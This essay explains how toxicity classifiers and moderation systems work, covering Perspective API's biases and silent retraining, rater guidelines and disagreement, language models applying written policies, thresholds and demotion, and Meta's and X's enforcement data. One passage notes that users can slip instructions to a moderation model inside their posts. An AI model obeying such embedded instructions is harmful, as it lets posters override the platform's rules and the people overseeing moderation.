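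The public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the raters' labelling guidelines accepted either.

Many researchers then used Perspective's score to measure something else, such as hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model. One group compared the scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold they chose. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged, and a perfect tool would score 1. A study that counted uncivil politicians this way would have been wrong about many of them.

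Comparing toxicity scores across languages can also mislead. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scores German text as more toxic than text in other languages, so a researcher could conclude that Germans are ruder. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

Perspective also had an undocumented limitation. It scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a long comment that opened with a polite paragraph and ended with a threat could receive a low score.

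### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was sensible because slang changes and the early versions had known biases. But users couldn't choose a version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences by rescoring a widely used collection of about 100,000 sentence openings. When the collection's creators scored it, before September 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings as toxic. By February 2023, that number had fallen to 11,676. The paper reports a fall of 49%, though these counts give 46%.

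They also rescored text from 37 language models in a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which changed the rankings of 24. An OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though its text was the same.

In an invented example, in 2020 a laboratory publishes a method for making a language model less toxic, and Perspective gives the model's output an average toxicity score of 0.40. In 2023 another laboratory's method gets 0.36 and appears better. But if the updated Perspective would give the older output 0.34, the older method is better. Pozzobon and colleagues found that researchers often compared scores from different versions of Perspective in this way, because copying published scores is easier than scoring old text again.

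The review by Hartmann and colleagues may make Perspective look worse than its rivals. They point out that Jigsaw published much more about its tool than most companies do, including tests of its biases, so outsiders could find more of its faults. In realistic tests, Perspective also detected hate speech better than academic models did, though still poorly.

### The closure

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw is not offering users direct help moving to another service. The shutdown also affects Perspective's classifiers for bridging traits.

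After that date, researchers will not be able to rescore old text or check published results. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that people can still study how it behaved. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines.

The existing alternatives have some of the same problems. Detoxify, a free classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with its own.

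Many forum operators are turning to general-purpose language models instead. A participant in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site for the Discourse forum software, recommends a feature that lets each community set its own instructions. The library group could allow swearing but prohibit slurs and hints about where people live. If the input also showed who was speaking to whom, the model might handle all four sample comments better than a single toxicity score could.

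When a language model judges toxicity, whoever writes its instructions chooses the definition. Two forums could both report that 3% of their comments are toxic while using different definitions, and either could change its wording at any time. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers who use a language model this way to publish its instructions and settings, and to prefer models whose version they can keep fixed.

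## Labelling guidelines: how a definition becomes training data

A classifier learns from raters' labels, not from the platform's published definition, so in practice "toxic" means whatever the raters marked as toxic. Somebody has to choose the examples, write the instructions, recruit the raters and decide what to do when they disagree. Any of these choices can change the labels even if the published definition stays the same.

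### From a written rule to a label

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) at Google and Jigsaw followed the usual steps to study how raters differ. They took 25,500 comments from a defunct news commenting platform and gave raters Perspective's public definition, with its test of whether a comment would make people leave. Raters labelled each comment very toxic, toxic, unsure or not toxic, and also marked insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks.

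Candidates first had to get at least 75% of 50 screening questions right, and they saw an explanation for each wrong answer. Screening keeps out careless people, but it may also keep out people who honestly see toxicity differently, and it teaches the rest to see it as the researchers do. Goyal and colleagues were aware of this risk and excluded ambiguous comments about the groups they were studying from the questions.

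The word used in the question also affects what people look for. In a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, people explained how they decide whether a post is hateful, offensive or toxic. They interpreted "toxic" most broadly. About a tenth included off-topic or unconstructive comments under "toxic", which nobody mentioned for "hateful".

Another pilot for that study tested how many raters a comment needs. Ten people rated each comment, and the researchers checked how soon the running average came within 10% of the average of all ten. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%. They chose five because of the cost, so for about a fifth of comments, a different five people might have given a noticeably different result.

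Raters often see a comment without the conversation around it, which makes remarks like the one about the councillor's walk home hard to label. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) describes a dataset in six languages whose raters did see the surrounding Reddit thread.

Labels also go out of date when a platform revises its guidelines. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that relabelling the old data is often impractical. A classifier may then learn from a mix of labels, some following the old guidelines and some the new.

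### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own view, while in prescriptive labelling they set it aside and apply a written rule. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive labels, whereas a company enforcing a policy needs prescriptive ones.

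Many datasets fall in between. One well-known set of hate speech guidelines looks prescriptive because it listed 11 criteria, but one of them was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, and each rater had to decide what that meant. The resulting labels are neither a proper survey of people's opinions nor the product of one rule applied consistently.

To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

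| Question to raters | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

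kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. In the first group, two raters gave the same answer 74% of the time. But people often match by chance when most answers in a group are the same, and the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%. Kappa is therefore only (0.74 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.2.

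The short definition described hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. It produced no more agreement among raters than asking for their personal opinions. Any system with a one-sentence definition of toxicity risks the same result, because raters will mostly fill the gaps with their own views.

Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in all three groups. The choice also makes the agreement of 0.78 more impressive, because the guidelines settled cases that people had found hard.

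### What agreement can't show

If the guideline were "Mark a comment as toxic if it contains a swear word," raters would almost never disagree, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be close to 1. Yet they would mark a friend's "You clever bastard!" as toxic and leave a veiled threat to a councillor unmarked. High agreement shows that raters understood a rule in the same way, but it is no evidence that the rule identifies harmful comments.

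Pressure for agreement may make a rule worse if its writers replace a difficult question about intent with an easy one about vocabulary. They may also overlook minorities who would have set a different boundary. In defence of prescriptive labelling, Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least make the chosen view visible, so others can challenge it.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists four sources of disagreement: differences between raters, unclear comments, unclear instructions and randomness. Better instructions or more context can reduce some of it, but people with different opinions will still disagree however clear the instructions are. Schouten and colleagues re-examined the conflicting labels in their own test data and found that both readings were often defensible.

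### Judging facts and judging violations

A platform might try to make labelling more objective by asking raters only about facts, such as whether a comment contains an insult, and having software apply the rule against insults. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

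The researchers invented four codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in a forum. Each code banned three features. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people said which features each item had, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an answer as a violation if it included any banned feature. Another twenty people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

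People reported more violations when they judged only the facts. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. People who knew the code were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, so the difference was not just a result of adding up three separate chances to find something wrong.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters give the benefit of the doubt when their answer accuses somebody. Calling a borderline remark an insult is a small mistake if the label only describes the remark, but a more serious one if the label gets the writer into trouble.

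Balagopalan and colleagues call their factual questions "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently. Asking whether a post meets a definition of hate speech is prescriptive for Röttger and colleagues, but Balagopalan and colleagues would class it as descriptive because it doesn't ask whether the post breaks a platform's rules.

Classifiers trained on factual labels also wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on rule judgments, when judged against people's decisions about the rule. Across the four codes, training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, training on rule judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

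For toxicity, though, the effect on individual labels seems modest. Only 3.5% of the forum comments received significantly different labels under the two methods, compared with 37.8% of the meals. It is also debatable which labels are better. Lenient labels protect the commenter, but someone who has received a veiled threat might prefer the stricter ones.

### How the raters' backgrounds affect the labels

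Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though in African American English the second sentence is an ordinary, inoffensive way of saying the first.

Sap and colleagues found that raters for two widely used collections of tweets had marked tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. The correlations between these labels and dialect were 0.42 in one collection and 0.35 in the other. Classifiers trained on the labels exaggerated the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not marked as offensive, one classifier wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. A classifier trained on the other collection wrongly flagged 26% of tweets in African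 American English and 4.5% of those in white-aligned English as abusive.

The researchers then asked new raters about 1,351 tweets. Some raters saw only the tweet, some were also told its probable dialect, and some were prompted to think about the author's likely race. Answers counted as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". When asked whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, raters who saw only the tweet averaged 0.55, while those given either kind of extra information averaged 0.44. Only the prompt about race significantly changed whether raters said the tweets offended them personally, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

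One extra line in the instructions can therefore change the labels, but the new labels may not be more accurate. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Raters' own experiences also affect their labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments, with five people rating each. The table compares different raters' odds of calling a random comment toxic, holding their other recorded traits constant.

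| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means the odds of calling a comment toxic are 64% higher, but the probability rises by less than that. If a rater who is not LGBTQ+ has a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 1.64 gives odds of 0.41, or a chance of 29%.

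Raters disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments. That figure includes differences as small as "slightly" versus "moderately" toxic, and the researchers had deliberately included many comments that people were likely to dispute.

Goyal and colleagues found much smaller effects. They recruited African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a third group who were neither, and collected five ratings per comment from each group. The third group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ group, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American group. The gap was wider for threats, with ratios of 0.82 and 0.71. African American raters were slightly less likely than the third group to see a comment as an insult.

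The two studies used different comments, but the instructions may explain part of the contrast. Goyal and colleagues trained and screened their raters, whereas raters in the other study were asked for their personal opinions.

Disagreements over individual comments also partly cancel out in these small average effects. For about 12% of the comments, the African American or LGBTQ group's average rating differed from the third group's by at least one point on the four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the groups agreed. The third group called the disputed comments toxic more often than the other groups did. With only five ratings from each group, some gaps of this size would occur by chance, but the results suggest that outsiders can be too strict as well as too lenient.

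### Three votes out of ten

Once the ratings are in, the developers have to combine them. Suppose a comment on the library post contains a phrase that sounds harmless to most people but that one local minority knows as an insult. Of the ten raters who label the comment, the three who belong to that minority call it toxic and the other seven don't.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to label each comment by majority vote. If three annotators call a comment toxic and seven do not, it is labelled non-toxic, and the classifier is trained to treat its wording as acceptable.

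Developers could instead keep the average, 0.3, and train the classifier to predict it. The average shows how many annotators dissented but not who they were, so a comment that annoyed three people at random would also get 0.3. The predicted share can also be wrong for other readers. When Perspective scored comments at about 0.9, only half of the participants in the study of 17,280 people agreed that the comments were toxic.

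A group-weighted vote uses the raters' identities:

score = g × (share of the group saying "toxic") + (1 − g) × (share of the others saying "toxic")

Here g is the weight given to the group the comment addresses. Setting g to 0.3 gives the ordinary average, since three of the ten raters belong to that group. The next table adds a second invented comment, in which a member of the minority uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The three minority raters find it harmless, and the other seven call it toxic.

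| Method | Insult only the group recognises | Friendly use of a reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Average score | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Group-weighted, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group-weighted, g = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Most severe rating | Toxic | Toxic |

If a comment counts as toxic when its score is above 0.5, giving the group's ratings a weight of 0.6 reverses both majority decisions. The system becomes stricter about the hidden insult and more lenient about the reclaimed slur. Using the most severe rating also catches the insult, but it penalises the friendly comment and allows a single unusual rater to decide the result.

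But three people's judgments are weak evidence of what a minority thinks. If only half of its members considered the phrase insulting, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three chosen at random all did. Ordinary recruitment may also provide no minority raters whose labels could be given extra weight. If the minority makes up 10% of raters and five people label each comment, about 59% of comments will have no rater from the minority. Developers would have to recruit from the group deliberately, as Goyal and colleagues did, but Zhang and colleagues warn that some people misstate their background to qualify for more work.

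The developers also need a reason to favour a group. In the survey, religious people were the most likely to call comments toxic, but that doesn't justify giving them more weight on comments about football. Extra weight makes more sense when a group understands the comment better than others do or bears the consequences of an error.

### When the labels change but the posts don't

Platforms also use labels to measure how much harmful content they show. They estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, by sampling views and having reviewers label the posts. If the reviewers become stricter, the estimate rises even if people see the same posts.

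This seems to have happened at Meta. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) recorded more adult nudity and more violent and graphic content on Facebook and Instagram, and more bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

For the following quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%. At the midpoints of those ranges, violating views rose by about half, from 65 to 100 per 100,000. Meta said that prevalence only "appeared to increase" and again pointed to reviewer training. In the same report, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta credited to better detection.

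Outsiders can't separate a change in labelling from a change in what people see, because they have only Meta's explanation. Meta could solve this by having reviewers label the same sample under the old and new procedures and publishing both results. The problem will come up again, since Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence.

### Models that read the policy

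Many forum operators are turning to general-purpose language models, which can apply a written policy to a post without training labels. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this method "policy-as-prompt". To change what counts as a violation, the platform edits the policy instead of relabelling thousands of examples and retraining a classifier.

Platforms have good reasons to try moderating with language models. Their policies have become too long for a moderator to keep in mind. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts about 3,000 words at Bluesky, 9,400 at X and 26,300 at Meta. Meta reported in December 2025 that, in a test, a language model was better at spotting celebrity impersonators than either the company's existing software or its human reviewers. Meta plans to move much of its enforcement to such models over the next few years.

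Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 Bluesky posts they had labelled themselves. The hardest part was a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which they judged only 2.7% unsafe. In the table, precision is the share of a system's flags that were correct, recall is the share of unsafe posts it caught, and F1 combines the two.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
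| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The best model's F1 score was nearly three times that of Bluesky's system because it caught many more unsafe posts. But almost half of its flags were wrong, while Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample. The sample had fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so a few different decisions would change the scores noticeably. Bluesky also doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so as a stand-in the researchers gave the models rules from Hive, a company whose software does some of Bluesky's labelling.

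### How much the wording matters

Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy the models received. When given only the names and short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Human raters had also needed more than a short definition.

At the same time, 95–96% of the models' decisions stayed the same when the level of detail changed. The two findings are compatible because most posts are easy to label. If a model flags eight posts in 100 under the short policy and only four of those eight under the long one, 96 decisions are unchanged, but half of the flagged posts are no longer penalised.

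Palla and colleagues cite research in which bullet points, capital letters or spacing changed language models' answers on various tasks. A moderation team could therefore unintentionally change what it enforces by tidying up the layout of its policy, without adding any detail.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts labelled by people from the affected communities. Agreement with the community's majority labels was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly all were below zero. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

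Those definitions helped some models and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. But it also became more lenient towards hateful uses of the slurs, so it would miss more real attacks.

The test was somewhat unfair because the raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which is often impossible to tell from a post. Several of the models are also old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a platform that wants to protect reclaimed language can't assume that adding a sentence to its policy will be enough.

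Vague policies cause a different problem. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model for applying written policies. It points out that a model given a rule against "offensive content about protected groups" could score well by relying on common ideas of what is offensive instead of following the rule. CoPE's developers therefore trained their model on contradictory policies, so that the same post broke one and complied with another. They also rewrote each policy until agreement on the labels reached at least 0.9. This teaches a model to follow the text closely, but a platform still has to ask whether the text is right.

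*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) notes that a commercial model given a platform's policy also follows its provider's instructions, which take priority over the platform's. Users can also try to manipulate the model by putting instructions to it in their posts. The paper concludes that a written policy in a prompt is not stable enough by itself.

### Where labels are still needed

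Some developers add past decisions to the policy as labelled examples. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 the most useful kind of examples instead of the written policy, its F1 score was almost the same, at 0.59, but the cost and time roughly tripled.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability instead of text. Similar past decisions generally helped Jev pick the right rule. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

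*Case as Judge* (2026) keeps the policy out of the prompt. Its system finds similar past cases and takes a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the stored cases instead of changing the model. This makes each change easy to trace, but mistakes in the stored labels will affect new decisions.

A platform that uses no examples in its prompt still needs some to check the results. Palla and colleagues say that testing whether a model has understood a policy often means comparing its decisions with human labels. The platform then has to choose raters, write their instructions and settle their disagreements, as it would for a classifier.

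Language models can also do much of the labelling. For ToxiREX, GPT-4o labelled the 125,000 training comments and native speakers labelled just under 3,000 for testing. People therefore supplied little more than 2% of the labels, but models' accuracy is measured against those labels.

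## From classifier score to demotion or removal

A classifier's score has no effect until the platform chooses a threshold and decides what to do with the posts above it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 out of a million posts break a platform's rule against threats, and the platform can set its threshold low or high.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threats caught (recall) | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
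| Threats missed | 200 | 400 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 999 (0.1%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 44% | 86% |

At the low threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent post in a thousand. But innocent posts outnumber threats by 999 to 1, so more than half of the flagged posts are innocent.

The 44% also makes the low threshold look better than it is. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 1,099 flags, and only 200 of them are correct. If a company lowers its threshold, the extra actions it takes will be right 18% of the time.

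Precision also depends on how common violations are. If a riot made threats ten times as common, the same classifier at the same low threshold would flag 8,000 threats and 990 innocent posts, and its precision would rise to 89%. This is one justification for changing the rules in an emergency. Meta says in *Types of Content We Demote* that it may temporarily adjust its enforcement in one region or during a critical event.

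A better classifier can improve precision and recall together. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a newer system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did in early tests, and its error rate was over 60% lower. Meta still has to choose a threshold for the new system, but each option results in fewer errors.

Platforms can also apply rules to a classifier's output. The blog post *Demoted, but not labelled* (onyxdigital, 2026) describes such rules in the code that X released in August. A language model reads a thread and flags replies that look like coordinated spam. X discards the result unless the model has flagged at least two posts, including the newest reply. It also discards the result if the person who started the thread has already replied to the suspected spammer. Both rules let some spam through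 to reduce false positives. X doesn't run this check on threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers.

### Why platforms demote instead of removing

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the score p is calibrated, which means that 70% of the posts scored 0.7 really do break the rule. Let B be the benefit of acting on a violating post and C the cost of acting on an innocent one. Acting does more good than harm on average if

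p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If removing an innocent post does four times as much harm as removing a threat does good, the platform should remove posts that score above 0.8.

If the platform can also demote posts, it removes fewer than before but acts on many more. In this example, demoting a threat prevents 70% of the harm, so B is 0.7. Demoting an innocent post does 0.7 units of harm, compared with 4 for removing it, because the author's followers can still find it. Demotion is then worthwhile when the probability that a post is a threat is above 0.5, and removal is better than demotion only above about 0.92.

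Setting a lower threshold for demotion than for removal makes sense only if demotion reduces the harm of a mistake by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit. If it halved both, the threshold for demotion would be 0.8, the same as for removal, and the platform would have no reason to demote anything.

The companies' policies broadly follow this logic. Meta says the strength of a demotion can depend on how confident its systems are and how often the person has broken its rules. X's *Our approach to recommendations* says that the company tries not to recommend posts that its automated systems have flagged but nobody has reviewed, and that some of those flags may be errors. For severe violations, X makes the author delete the post. In 2023, Twitter presented limits on reach as a way to move beyond a "leave up versus take down" choice.

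But some limits on reach are close to removal. X's *Our range of enforcement options* includes mild limits, such as moving a post down among the replies, and severe ones, such as restricting it to its author's profile, where few people will come across it. Wrongly restricting a post to the profile harms its author almost as much as wrongly removing it, so the platform should be almost as sure before it acts.

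### Why demotion is hard to notice and appeal

People know when X has made them take down a post, because they can't post again until they delete it or appeal. When X demotes a post, the user may see only that it got fewer views than usual, which can have many other causes. X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* lists experiments, spam detection, low quality and technical problems, as well as rule violations, and the post may also just have interested few people.

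X announced that from April 2023 it would label posts whose reach it had limited for breaking its rules, and that authors could appeal against the label. The labels don't help people whose posts X limits for other reasons. Elon Musk had promised more around the time he took over Twitter. According to Fortune (2023), he wrote that users would be able to see whether the company had "shadowbanned" them (limited their reach without telling them), why, and how to appeal.

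In August 2026, X began testing a tool called Under the Hood that partly keeps this promise. Roboin (2026), in *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”*, describes the tool's report on one account. The account published 383 posts in July, and X labelled two of them as possible spam and hid them from recommendations to non-followers. The report covered only the previous month and didn't identify the two posts, so Roboin had no way to judge whether X had made a mistake or to argue that it had.

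Some demotions may not appear in the tool. The blogger Onyxdigital found that X's code exempts government accounts and some high-reputation accounts from a spam label but can still give their replies a ranking score of zero. A tool that shows only labels would not show these users that demotion. However, Onyxdigital had not seen the tool's output, and only X knows how often this happens. In the EU, platforms must give users a statement of reasons for a demotion.

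Hidden demotions also make a classifier's mistakes harder for the platform to find. When people appeal against a removal, they point out possible errors. If few people know that the platform has demoted their posts, few will appeal, and a classifier that makes many mistakes can look accurate.

### What Meta has stopped demoting

Meta keeps a public list of the kinds of content it demotes for everyone on Facebook, and its *Content Distribution Guidelines* record changes to the list. Meta added demotions for hostile speech, bullying and probable threats in December 2021, and for false claims about Covid-19 in March 2022. But from March 2022 to July 2025, it removed 23 guidelines.

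In October 2023, Meta dropped its guideline on borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. This was the most important guideline it removed. Meta now uses personalised ranking to handle borderline content, such as profanity, gory images, sexually suggestive photos and borderline hate speech. It says it makes this content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it".

In the library example, a reader who dislikes swearing might no longer see the insult to the councillor, while a reader who enjoys a heated argument would still see it. This is a sensible way to deal with offence but a poor one for harm to others. The people who most want to read borderline hate speech about a minority will keep seeing it, and they may also be the most likely to act on it. Members of the minority may see less of it, but that doesn't change how their neighbours treat them.

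In July 2025 Meta removed another fourteen guidelines. They covered, among other things:

- sensationalist health content
- unsafe reporting about suicide
- posts by people who repeatedly break the rules
- posts that show signs of suspicious virality
- unoriginal news articles
- low-quality comments
- pages that Meta's systems predict are spam

Meta explained only one of these removals, saying it now used personalised ranking for comments that people are likely to report or hide. It gave no reason for the other thirteen, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped demoting the content, started removing it or covered it with another rule. In 2022 Meta dropped a guideline on people with multiple accounts because its main rules already covered them. It no longer lists posts by repeat offenders, but it still says that a person's past violations can affect how strongly it demotes their posts.

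The changelog was also wrong for about two years. In October 2024 Meta disclosed that it had not used its demotion for fake accounts since 2022 and had forgotten to record the change. The guideline on content that probably breaks Meta's rules is still in place, with an update on terrorism in July 2025.

### X's two sets of rules

X applies stricter rules to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The code it released in January 2026 already had two safety levels, one for posts from followed accounts and a stricter one for recommendations (codepointer, 2026, *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that in the August code, a post skips 26 checks if the viewer follows its author.

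These checks come after ranking. X selects 50 posts for a feed but shows only 35, so that it can drop some without leaving gaps. Under the rules, X can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. If X drops a post, replies that depend on it can disappear too.

Several of the extra checks use high-recall classifiers, which have a low threshold and so wrongly flag more posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X would accept those mistakes for strangers' posts because viewers lose little when X wrongly hides a post they never asked for, whereas they have asked to see posts from accounts they follow.

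In the earlier example, this would mean using the high threshold for followers and the low one for everyone else. The platform would hide 700 posts from everybody, 600 of them threats. It would hide another 1,099 only from non-followers, and 899 of those would be innocent.

Wrong flags hurt some authors more than others. A newcomer who gets 95% of their views from strangers would lose nearly their whole audience, while a celebrity who gets 30% from strangers would keep most of theirs. Newcomers are also the people X's boost for little-seen posts is supposed to help.

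Besides spam, X won't recommend posts that promote weapons, some hacked material, "marginally abusive" posts or anything from accounts that have recently broken the rules. An account's followers can still see this content. That makes sense for spam, because people can unfollow a spammer, but less sense for posts that stir up hatred, because an extremist's followers are more likely than strangers to be persuaded. X can still remove a post for everyone if it is sure that the violation is severe, so the problem mainly concerns milder posts and those X is less sure about.

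### What Meta changed in January 2025

In January 2025, Meta changed both its rules and the way it looked for violations, after deciding that it had been making too many enforcement mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "over-enforcing our rules" and "limiting legitimate political debate".

Meta's new hateful conduct policy allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", Fortune (2025) reports. Meta said that political and religious debate often includes such claims. The policy still bans Holocaust denial, blackface and some slurs. According to a critical analysis in Tech Policy Press, Meta also removed its bans on calling women property and non-binary people "it". A platform can remove fewer posts like these without changing its classifiers, because the posts no longer break its rules.

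Meta also cut back its proactive enforcement, in which its systems look for violations before anyone reports them. For problems such as bullying, harassment and self-harm, it would act only after a user reported a post. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune that this change worried him more than the end of the company's fact-checking programme, which got most of the attention.

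A platform that raises its threshold still acts on the posts with the highest classifier scores. If it waits for reports instead, even an obvious violation stays up until somebody complains, and often the target has to read the abuse and report it.

Meta's proactive enforcement dropped by roughly half in the months after the changes, according to the company's own figures, cited in the WIRED article *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* (2026).

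### What Meta's figures show

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that enforcement precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one in eleven of Facebook's enforcement actions was a mistake. Meta began publishing this figure only in 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes improved precision.

A platform can have high precision and still miss most violations. In the first example, raising the threshold almost doubled precision but doubled the number of threats the platform missed. A company that acted on only the ten most obvious threats in a million posts might have a precision of 100%.

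The average may also hide large differences between categories. If 90% of a platform's actions are against spam, with a precision of 95%, and the other 10% are against hateful conduct, with a precision of 55%, the overall precision is still 91%.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists a proactive rate for hateful conduct but not recall. The proactive rate, which is easy to mistake for recall, is the share of the posts Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported them. If a platform acts on 200 of 1,000 hateful posts and finds 190 of those 200 itself, its proactive rate is 95% but its recall is 20%.

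Missed violations often come to light one at a time. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, for instance, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video that contained hate speech against refugees. A single case like this doesn't show how many other violations Meta misses.

The best public evidence about what remains on the platform is prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Meta says it stayed about the same in most categories in the first half of 2026, with two exceptions:

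| Category | Platform | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Meta describes the increases in violent content as 0.05%, but it means 0.05 percentage points. Measured from the middle of each range, violent content's share of views rose by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram. The rise on Facebook roughly cancels out the fall of late 2025, which Meta had credited to better detection.

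### Four times as many hateful comments

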